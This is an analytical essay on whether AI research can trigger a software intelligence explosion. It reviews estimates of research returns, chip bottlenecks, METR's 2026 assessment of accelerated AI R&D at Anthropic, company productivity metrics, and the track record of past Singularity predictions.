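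If outsiders believe that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and it really took 10^26, its software is three times as efficient as they thought. Correcting such an error would raise estimates of software progress, and therefore of r. But Kaplan compares algorithms with training runs, whereas r relates algorithms to research effort, which has also been growing very fast. He still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that artificial researchers would soon run short of it.

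Some algorithms work better at large scale, which calls for a correction in the other direction. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes small models 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. If companies discover the design while their training runs are small and then build much larger ones, it seems to have improved software fourfold. With a fixed stock of chips, they could not have enlarged the training runs and would have missed most of that gain.

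Davidson considers the effect small because he thinks companies compare new algorithms with old ones every few months, and training runs do not grow much in that time. But his example of how a company might make the comparison suggests a larger effect. In it, new algorithms look a little over three times as efficient as last year's, but only 2.5 times as efficient when tested at last year's scale. That difference would lower r by about a quarter, enough to bring an estimate of 1.2 below 1. The figures are invented, but even a modest correction matters when most estimates are so close to 1.

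Better data also make r hard to estimate. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), the study behind Patel's argument about data, found that between 2019 and 2025 better data cut the computing small models needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If future progress also depends mostly on data, r measures how easily AI could improve its own training data, and nobody can yet estimate that from the number of researchers or papers.

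Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had learned most of what they could from records like these and should run experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign groups of researchers different amounts of computing power and count the useful algorithms each group finds. It could also test whether methods that work in small models keep working in large ones. They acknowledged that tests at the largest scale need as much computing power as a leading model, so few organisations could run them.

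### When researchers have to queue for chips

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that doubling the number of artificial researchers doubles the research effort. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

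How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and a company with many researchers can manage with few experiments. Extra researchers soon have nothing useful to do if it is below 1, because thinking and experiments are then complements. The table shows how research effort changes as the number of researchers grows, when the number of chips stays fixed and computing starts with two thirds of the weight.

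| Number of researchers | Substitutes (elasticity 2) | Middle case (elasticity 1) | Complements (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3 times the effort | 2.2 times | 1.43 times |
| 1,000 times as many | 126 times | 10 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000,000 times as many | 112,000 times | 100 times | 1.5 times |

In the last column, research effort can never rise by more than half, so no value of r could produce an explosion. Better software would add researchers without adding much research. In the middle case, an explosion is possible but much harder. Research effort rises only with the cube root of the number of researchers, so r has to be above 3. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that this would put all their estimates below the threshold for an explosion, and their OpenAI figure of 0.96 would become about 0.3.

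In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the way AI companies responded to changing prices. If computing becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company will buy more of it per researcher. If the quantity responds more than proportionately to the price, computing and researchers are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu analysed their data in two ways, one of which indicated substitutes and the other complements.

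An invented example shows how the same records can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a company buys three times as much computing per researcher. The quantity has changed by more than the price, so computing and researchers look like substitutes. But suppose also that the largest models have become six times as big, and a useful experiment therefore needs six times as much computing. Each experiment now costs three times as much relative to wages, and the company runs half as many per researcher. The number of experiments has changed by less than their price, so experiments and researchers look like complements.

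The disagreement is therefore about what counts as an experiment. If small tests reveal which ideas are good, the right measure is the amount of computing, and clever researchers can get by with less of it. If ideas have to be tested near full size, what matters is the number of full-size experiments, which hardly rises when chips are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Davidson's hypothetical design supports the second view, because a researcher who saw only a 1.1-fold gain in a small test might well discard it.

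### More researchers or better ones

The standard equation treats ten mediocre researchers as equal to one who is ten times as productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

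His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip can do on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, and progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more and more tasks, leaving too little computing power for each. An explosion requires r to be above 1 for both, and the lower of the two values determines the long-run pace.

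Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is that a job cannot go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it stays at its old speed. This is correct if each kind of work is useless without a fixed amount of every other kind, but Tadepalli's model allows some substitution between them, with an elasticity of 0.61. If people concentrate on the last tenth of the tasks and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, total research capacity in the model can reach about 370 times what people could manage alone. People never drop out of research completely, but an explosion is possible if their share of the tasks shrinks quickly enough.

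He estimated capability from METR's figures for the growing length of software tasks that AI can complete. Combining this trend with the range of task lengths gave an r of 3.45 for capability, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency he used earlier studies of algorithms, which gave 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew values at random from these ranges many times, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the draws.

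That percentage reflects uncertainty in the evidence more than it predicts the future, because it depends heavily on the rate of efficiency progress, the figure on which existing studies differ most. Among the fifth of draws with the slowest progress, none produced an explosion, and among the fifth with the fastest, 85 per cent did. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24 per cent.

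The 49 per cent figure also doesn't account for the shortage of chips for experiments. Tadepalli models only the computing that runs artificial researchers, and leaves training and experiments to future work. A limit on experiments could only lower the figure, and would lower it a great deal if extra researchers could do little to make up for missing experiments.

### Measuring today's loop

Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how strong the loop already is. It has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. The loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its links, so the loop can be weak even when two of the links are strong.

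They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By their calculation, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Judging by AI engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents were launched. At that rate, a ten-point rise makes research 2.4 times as productive, but to sustain the loop it would have to make research four times as productive.

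On these figures, the loop has about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and there is ample evidence that it is getting stronger. But the 9 per cent depends on reports by engineers, who may misjudge how much faster they work. An engineer who writes code twice as fast also doesn't find good algorithms twice as fast. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They saw no overwhelming evidence for any particular bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

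Naam estimates a much larger shortfall: he thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. He took his model of the loop from Cunningham and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from the figures he used. In Smith's summary, Naam argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process, and that each gain in ability speeds up research by less than the one before. He also expects AI companies to need exponentially more money and computing power just to keep up the present pace.

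The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion from research spending in November 2026. Smith reports that they found that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress had cost more than the last. They also fitted a model of self-improvement to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

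An explosion can happen even if each doubling of software efficiency takes more research than the one before. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that r is 1.25, each doubling takes about 1.74 times as much research as the last. But each doubling also doubles the number of artificial researchers, so they finish the next one sooner. The feedback loop runs down only if the research needed for a doubling more than doubles each time. Garicano and Imas therefore need to show that the research needed is rising that quickly. Total spending is a poor guide to this because it also reflects what companies pay for chips and staff.

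All these measurements also come from a feedback loop that still includes people. An AI that speeds up coding may add little to research while people choose the experiments, but a great deal once AI can choose them too. Weak feedback today is therefore good evidence that an explosion has not begun, but weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation.

### Loops through chips and the economy

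Better software can also accelerate progress through other industries. AI might help design better chips, and companies can use income from AI to buy more of them. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of such links, in which each sector's discoveries make research easier in others. Cunningham and colleagues use it to work out when a whole network of sectors accelerates.

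Software and chips could accelerate together even if neither could alone. For a sector to accelerate, doubling its level must more than double the speed of its research, so that the next doubling takes less time. If doubling the level of software multiplies the speed of software research by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, and the same is true of chips, neither sector meets this condition alone. But if doubling either one also multiplies the speed of research in the other by 2^0.5, then doubling both makes research in each 2^1.2, or about 2.3, times as fast, which is enough for both to accelerate.

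A study of software alone can therefore be right that r is below 1 and still miss an explosion. But the wider loops are slower, because companies have to design the chips, build the factories and find the electricity. These loops also depend on AI being useful enough to pay for this, so slow adoption would weaken them. This acceleration would probably take years rather than months, and it would be much easier to see from outside the AI companies.

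### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | Who does the research | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | AI alone | AI researchers find ways round the shortage of chips | r probably above 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | AI alone | Papers measure research effort | r above 1 in three fields |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's resources | AI alone | Computing counts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed | r about 0.3 |
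| Tadepalli | AI does a growing share | Experiments never run short of chips | Explosion in 49 per cent of draws |
| Cunningham and colleagues | People with today's AI | Engineers' reports show how much AI helps | About 60 per cent of the strength needed |
| Naam | People with today's AI | Recent data are a good guide to the next few years | 10 to 20 per cent of the strength needed |

The shortage of chips for experiments makes the largest difference. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's resources falls from nearly 1 to about 0.3 if the number of chips stops growing, and correcting for missing papers or academic research is unlikely to change it as much. The experiments they proposed on computing budgets would test the effect of the shortage directly, and AI companies could run them now.

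Some other disagreements would shrink if companies published more. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. OpenAI and Anthropic have now released curves showing how well their models predict text, going back to 2023 or earlier. But these curves plot results against time, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

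### What would end an explosion

Even if r is above 1 today, it could fall later. Suppose that the difference between λ and β starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.04 with each doubling of software efficiency, because the remaining ideas get harder to find at an increasing rate. The difference reaches zero after ten doublings, when the software is about 1,000 times as efficient and progress is about 4.6 times as fast as at the start. After that, progress slows. This episode would initially meet the condition for an explosion and might change the world, but progress would never come close to infinite speed.

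Some parts of AI software can improve only up to a clear limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If these already use half of the chip's theoretical capacity, they can become at most twice as fast. Parts that AI cannot improve also limit progress, as Thorstad argues about bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues call a burst of progress that ends at such limits a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with things that are easy to check.

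The acceleration might also stay within AI research if, as Reed argued, other abilities depend on data that a better algorithm doesn't provide. Efficiency would then rise quickly inside AI companies, while the models became more useful elsewhere at about the old pace.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that faster-than-exponential growth has to reach infinity at a finite date only because the equation uses a power of A. If the growth rate instead rises with the logarithm of A, doubling times shrink roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and progress keeps accelerating without becoming infinite at any finite date. Nobody has evidence good enough to tell the two kinds of growth apart.

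He also notes that these models mostly measure how cheaply AI can do research at a human level. They describe an explosion in the amount of research labour, without any gain in intelligence. That makes them conservative in one respect, since AI could put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent if that brought better returns.

Ord's main concern is the generation time, which is how long it takes one AI system to produce the next. If it stays at three months and every generation is ten times as capable as the last, AI becomes 10,000 times as capable each year, which is extremely fast but still exponential. Even if the gains grew from one generation to the next, capability would be finite after any number of years. The formula reaches infinity only if the generation time falls rapidly towards zero.

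Companies can shorten training by improving an existing model instead of retraining it from the beginning, or by using more efficient algorithms. Both methods have limits, because calculations take time and some have to wait for the results of others. In the mathematical model that Chan and colleagues used, infinitely many doublings take place in its final two months, which is less time than a single training run can take now.

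## Whether AI progress is already speeding up

Models of self-improvement differ on where the feedback loop would lead, but in nearly all of them progress speeds up well before it becomes explosive. Believers and sceptics therefore care about the same measurement, the pace of AI progress now compared with a year or two ago. A faster pace would not by itself show that an explosion had begun. If a test score that used to rise by 10 points a year now rises by 20, progress has doubled in speed, but the rate might stay at 20, whereas in an explosion it would go on to 40 and then 80.

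### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

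Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

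The result also depends on how hard the test tasks are, which nobody can measure directly. A model that starts to solve the hardest tasks has improved a great deal if they are far harder than the rest, but much less if they are only slightly harder. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. If its normal pace was a third faster than in those months, the speed-up would be about 1.4 times instead of 1.9.

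METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher told it that hiring had probably contributed most. But METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

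So far AI has mostly helped people do research. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

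### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said that this information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

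METR based its estimate of "about twice as fast" partly on evidence it could not publish, so readers who trust METR can give the estimate more weight than the index alone would justify. Others have only the index and a range that starts at 1.1. METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the companies because it depends on them for access. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

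A factor of two matters because it is part of the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" in Anthropic's safety policy, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), it was less confident of this than before, because models had begun to score too close to the maximum on its most concrete tests for further gains to show. The private version of the report gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that exceeding two seemed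 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read it as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold. That doesn't quite follow from the 1.9 figure, because METR compared the past year with the preceding nineteen months, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If those nineteen months were slow for Anthropic, the policy's baseline is higher. But AI was already helping somewhat in 2025, so the gain over research without AI may be larger than METR's comparison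 suggests. In an amended share-sale filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

### What the companies count

AI companies also publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. The table gives five measures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

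| Measure | Earlier | Later | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 | Code differs greatly in value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 | AI may write longer or less useful code |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, compared with having no AI | None given | 4 times as much in March 2026 (median of 130 people) | People judge their own speed badly |
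| Speed-up Claude achieves on a piece of training code | 3 times in May 2025 | 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the checks in advance |
| How often Claude suggests a better next step than the researcher took | 51% in November 2025 | 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong |

The last measure is the most interesting because it concerns judgement, which critics of the intelligence explosion often expect AI to lack. But it rests on only 129 moments, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and another copy of Claude decided which suggestion was better. Anthropic presents it as a way to compare models over time, not as a fair contest with people. The company also calls the eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

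Anthropic has also charted the share of its research work that AI leads, which rose from 1 per cent to 26 per cent within months in 2026. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from this data and concluded that Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Such a forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. Another period of the same length would take the share to 51 per cent if it rises in a straight line, but to 92 per cent if the ratio of AI-led work to other work grows by the same factor again. In either case, as Narayanan warns, handing a task to AI is not the same as automating the whole process, and neither guarantees faster progress.

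OpenAI and Google have released data on the length of research tasks that AI can complete for their own staff, measured by the time a person would need. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with the lengths predicted from test scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, the predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

A gap of that size could be just a delay. If task lengths keep doubling roughly every four months, as Anthropic reports, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than either the test scores or *AI 2027* implied. But four months is a short period, and those forecasts were for such rapid growth that real research ability could fall well short of them and still be improving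 faster than it did in 2025.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

These figures often count code, mainly because it is easy to count. In a July note for METR (2026), with which some of his colleagues disagreed, Thomas Kwa considered what could explain an eightfold rise in code. AI's code might be more than twice as long as human code that does the same thing. AI might also have sped up low-stakes work more than twentyfold, producing code that nobody would have bothered to write before and is worth only 5 to 20 per cent as much. Kwa still thought it plausible that AI had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve.

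Even if AI helps researchers a lot, overall progress may speed up only modestly. Cotra works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping researchers. AI improves through larger training runs and better software. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, software must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up AI caused, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

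Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is that labour has to rise about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed.

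These numbers are very sensitive to the assumptions. If computing has two thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation from OpenAI's resources, labour has to rise by the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times, even before the easy ideas run out. Kwa guessed that a rise of only about 3.5 times would double overall progress. If thinking were such a poor substitute for experiments that extra labour could never raise research effort by more than half, AI could hardly have sped up research as much as METR believes. So METR's finding, if it is right, is evidence against the most severe version of the chip bottleneck.

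Cotra's tenfold guess is close to what the staff report. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, their estimates of the gain from the best internal model averaged about 12 times. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to distrust such reports. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers carried out 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

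This trial tested the tools of early 2025, but people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that returning programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, though the margin of error included no gain at all. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or withheld the tasks on which it would help them most. METR therefore thought the true gain was probably larger than it had measured.

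In a study of AI users published in May, METR (2026) called surveys a "flawed but useful" supplement to other evidence, noting that people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. That month METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Self-reports can overstate AI's benefit if programmers forget the hours they spent correcting its mistakes, or understate it if they compare times only on familiar tasks and leave out experiments that nobody would have attempted without AI.

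### The sceptical reading

In September 2026, before METR's report, Naam argued that AI's help with AI research was not producing runaway acceleration. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave a similar account in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive", and that researchers still run into bottlenecks wherever the models have weak judgement or cannot check their own work.

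In the same discussion, Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said AI might become extremely good at everything people put into a test but remain persistently worse at real work. He thought this unlikely because training already produces some general ability. But if it happened, an index built from tests could keep accelerating even if research did not.

Tests are also getting harder to interpret. *Understanding AI* suggests that METR's chart of the length of software tasks AI can complete, especially its figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, has done much to create the impression that progress is accelerating.

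That figure is very uncertain because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The leading model a few months earlier had managed about 5 hours, so the range extends from almost no improvement to more than three doublings.

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares, which is another reason for suspicion. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, puts more emphasis on culture than on money. He thinks the competitive atmosphere in San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any alarm about the pace of progress, especially now that their employees work alongside thousands of agents. That is a reason to discount what employees say in interviews and polls.

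METR's assessment answers some of these points better than others, but it makes it hard to maintain that progress has not sped up at all. The scores of unreleased models continue along a steeper line, which doesn't fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's public models alone could be read that way, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result also surprised people who were already worried about an intelligence explosion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

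There is also less reason to suspect a financial motive. METR does not profit from the share sale, and Anthropic's public report in August claimed less acceleration than its private one, whereas a company that wanted to exaggerate would have claimed more in public. But Anthropic chose which parts of METR's evidence the public could see.

METR's estimate does little to answer the objection about tests, because it covers well-specified tasks, and METR itself regards the connection with broader ability as uncertain. Nor does it refute Naam's claim that there is no runaway acceleration. METR found a higher rate of progress in the second of two periods, and one such increase cannot show that the rate will keep rising. If AI causes most of the speed-up and nothing else slows progress, better models should raise the pace again, and a similar assessment in late 2027 should find progress well above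 twice the old rate. If the rate were still about double, Naam's reading would look much stronger.

### "The singularity is here"

Some people in the industry think the Singularity has already begun. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.

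Jack Clark went further in a lecture to economists and officials at the IMF's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark 2026). "The singularity is here", he told them, and he asked them to expect science as a whole to speed up in the coming years. His evidence included AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate remotely. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

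Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 paper but defined the singularity more mildly, as a time when AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, so that people find it hard to keep up. This is close to Kurzweil's account of growth too fast for unaided people to follow. Vinge's Singularity also required superhuman minds. AI now surpasses people at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but METR found that it could not yet carry out the most important parts of AI research by itself. By Vinge's standard, Clark may be describing the approach to the Singularity, and Clark himself wrote of its "early stages" when he introduced the lecture.

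Altman's usage is further from Vinge's. Although he thought we had passed the event horizon, he predicted what the following years would bring, and he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He thought the change would be gradual and that each new wonder would soon seem routine. If he is right, much of life will remain predictable, and his "gentle" Singularity will lack the unpredictability that gave the idea its name.

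Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, uses "Singularity" to mean economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail. By that definition, the Singularity has clearly not begun, because the growth of world output has not yet picked up. It is less clear whether an intelligence explosion, as Good described it, has begun. Its first stage could look much like what METR measured, a company whose AI helps it build better AI at about twice the old pace, but the same measurements would also fit a one-time increase in speed.

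## How predictions of the Singularity have fared

Clark and Altman are unusual in saying that the Singularity has begun. Most people who have given a date for it chose one that was then in the future, and some of those dates have passed. The table leaves out von Foerster's prediction, which was about population.

| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | More likely than not, people will build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Wrong |
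| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive, and he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky's institute | 2001 | AI will surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | AI will match people by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | People will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 | Open |

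Good's error was mild, because he claimed only that the machine was more likely than not. If he meant 60 per cent, he accepted a 40 per cent chance of being wrong. The forecast from Yudkowsky's institute was a worse error. It allowed a range of fifteen years and assumed that the institute's own small team would build the AI. Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

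Vinge, who died in 2024, was right that the Singularity would not happen before 2005, and the period he predicted for it has four years left. Kurzweil's predicted date of 2029 looked extreme in 1999, but it now lies between the dates that Kokotajlo and Erdil give for comparable abilities.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil's two main dates are still to come, but his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. In 2010 he graded the 2009 list himself. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 "entirely correct" and another 12 "essentially correct", a success rate of 86 per cent.

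Independent scorers have been much less generous. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of its five case studies. Volunteers who assessed the 2009 list found about as many predictions wrong as right. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, later split the 2019 list into 105 statements and collected 3,078 verdicts from 34 volunteers. About half of the verdicts were "false", and about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true".

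The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, and they rated all five false. These were all about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance. In one, Kurzweil predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. His highest-rated prediction was that an underclass would still exist, followed by the prediction that privacy would remain a political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

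Part of the gap between his score and theirs comes from how people divide the text into predictions. Suppose a passage makes three separate claims, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. A scorer who counts each claim will mark 80 per cent of them correct, while one who requires the whole passage to be right will mark only about 51 per cent of such passages correct.

Scores can also depend on how assessors read a prediction's grammar. *Assessing Kurzweil* reported the 2009 scores, and a comment on it points out that "X is Y" could mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil wrote that computers would be "embedded everywhere", including in walls, tables and jewellery. This is true if it means that a few such products exist, but false if it means that most tables contain a computer. Another comment notes that misreadings will tend to lower his score, because a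 prediction he never meant to make will probably be false.

Kurzweil also stands to gain from a good score. He helped to found Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argued that such ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. The volunteers had no such stake, so their scores are the better guide, though reading the predictions more strictly or loosely could change those scores considerably.

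A prediction can also come true for the wrong reason. Contrary to Kurzweil's forecast, most teaching and meetings still took place in person in 2019. The pandemic moved them online a year later, without any great advance in technology. His record on consumer products is weak evidence about his prediction for 2029, because headsets had to attract buyers, whereas that prediction will come true if anyone builds an AI that can do everything people can do by then.

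### Always twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had already studied a much larger set of forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 included a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Armstrong and Sotala used the data to test the "Maes–Garreau law", proposed by Kevin Kelly in 2007, which says that people predict a technology that could save them from death will arrive just before they would otherwise die. If the law held, it would support critics who attribute belief in the Singularity to fear of death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the forecaster would live for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected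 death.

If the law held, older forecasters would expect AI much sooner than younger ones, since they have fewer years left. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. Some forecasters may still have chosen their dates out of hope, but the group shows no sign of it.

A second old joke, that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, fit the data better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put it between 16 and 25 years ahead. A date that close makes the subject seem important, but it is far enough away that few people will remember the forecast when it fails. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

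Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. People still quote this result, but it rests on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

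Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again and found that 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead. These differences may reflect who chooses to work on AGI more than what AGI researchers know.

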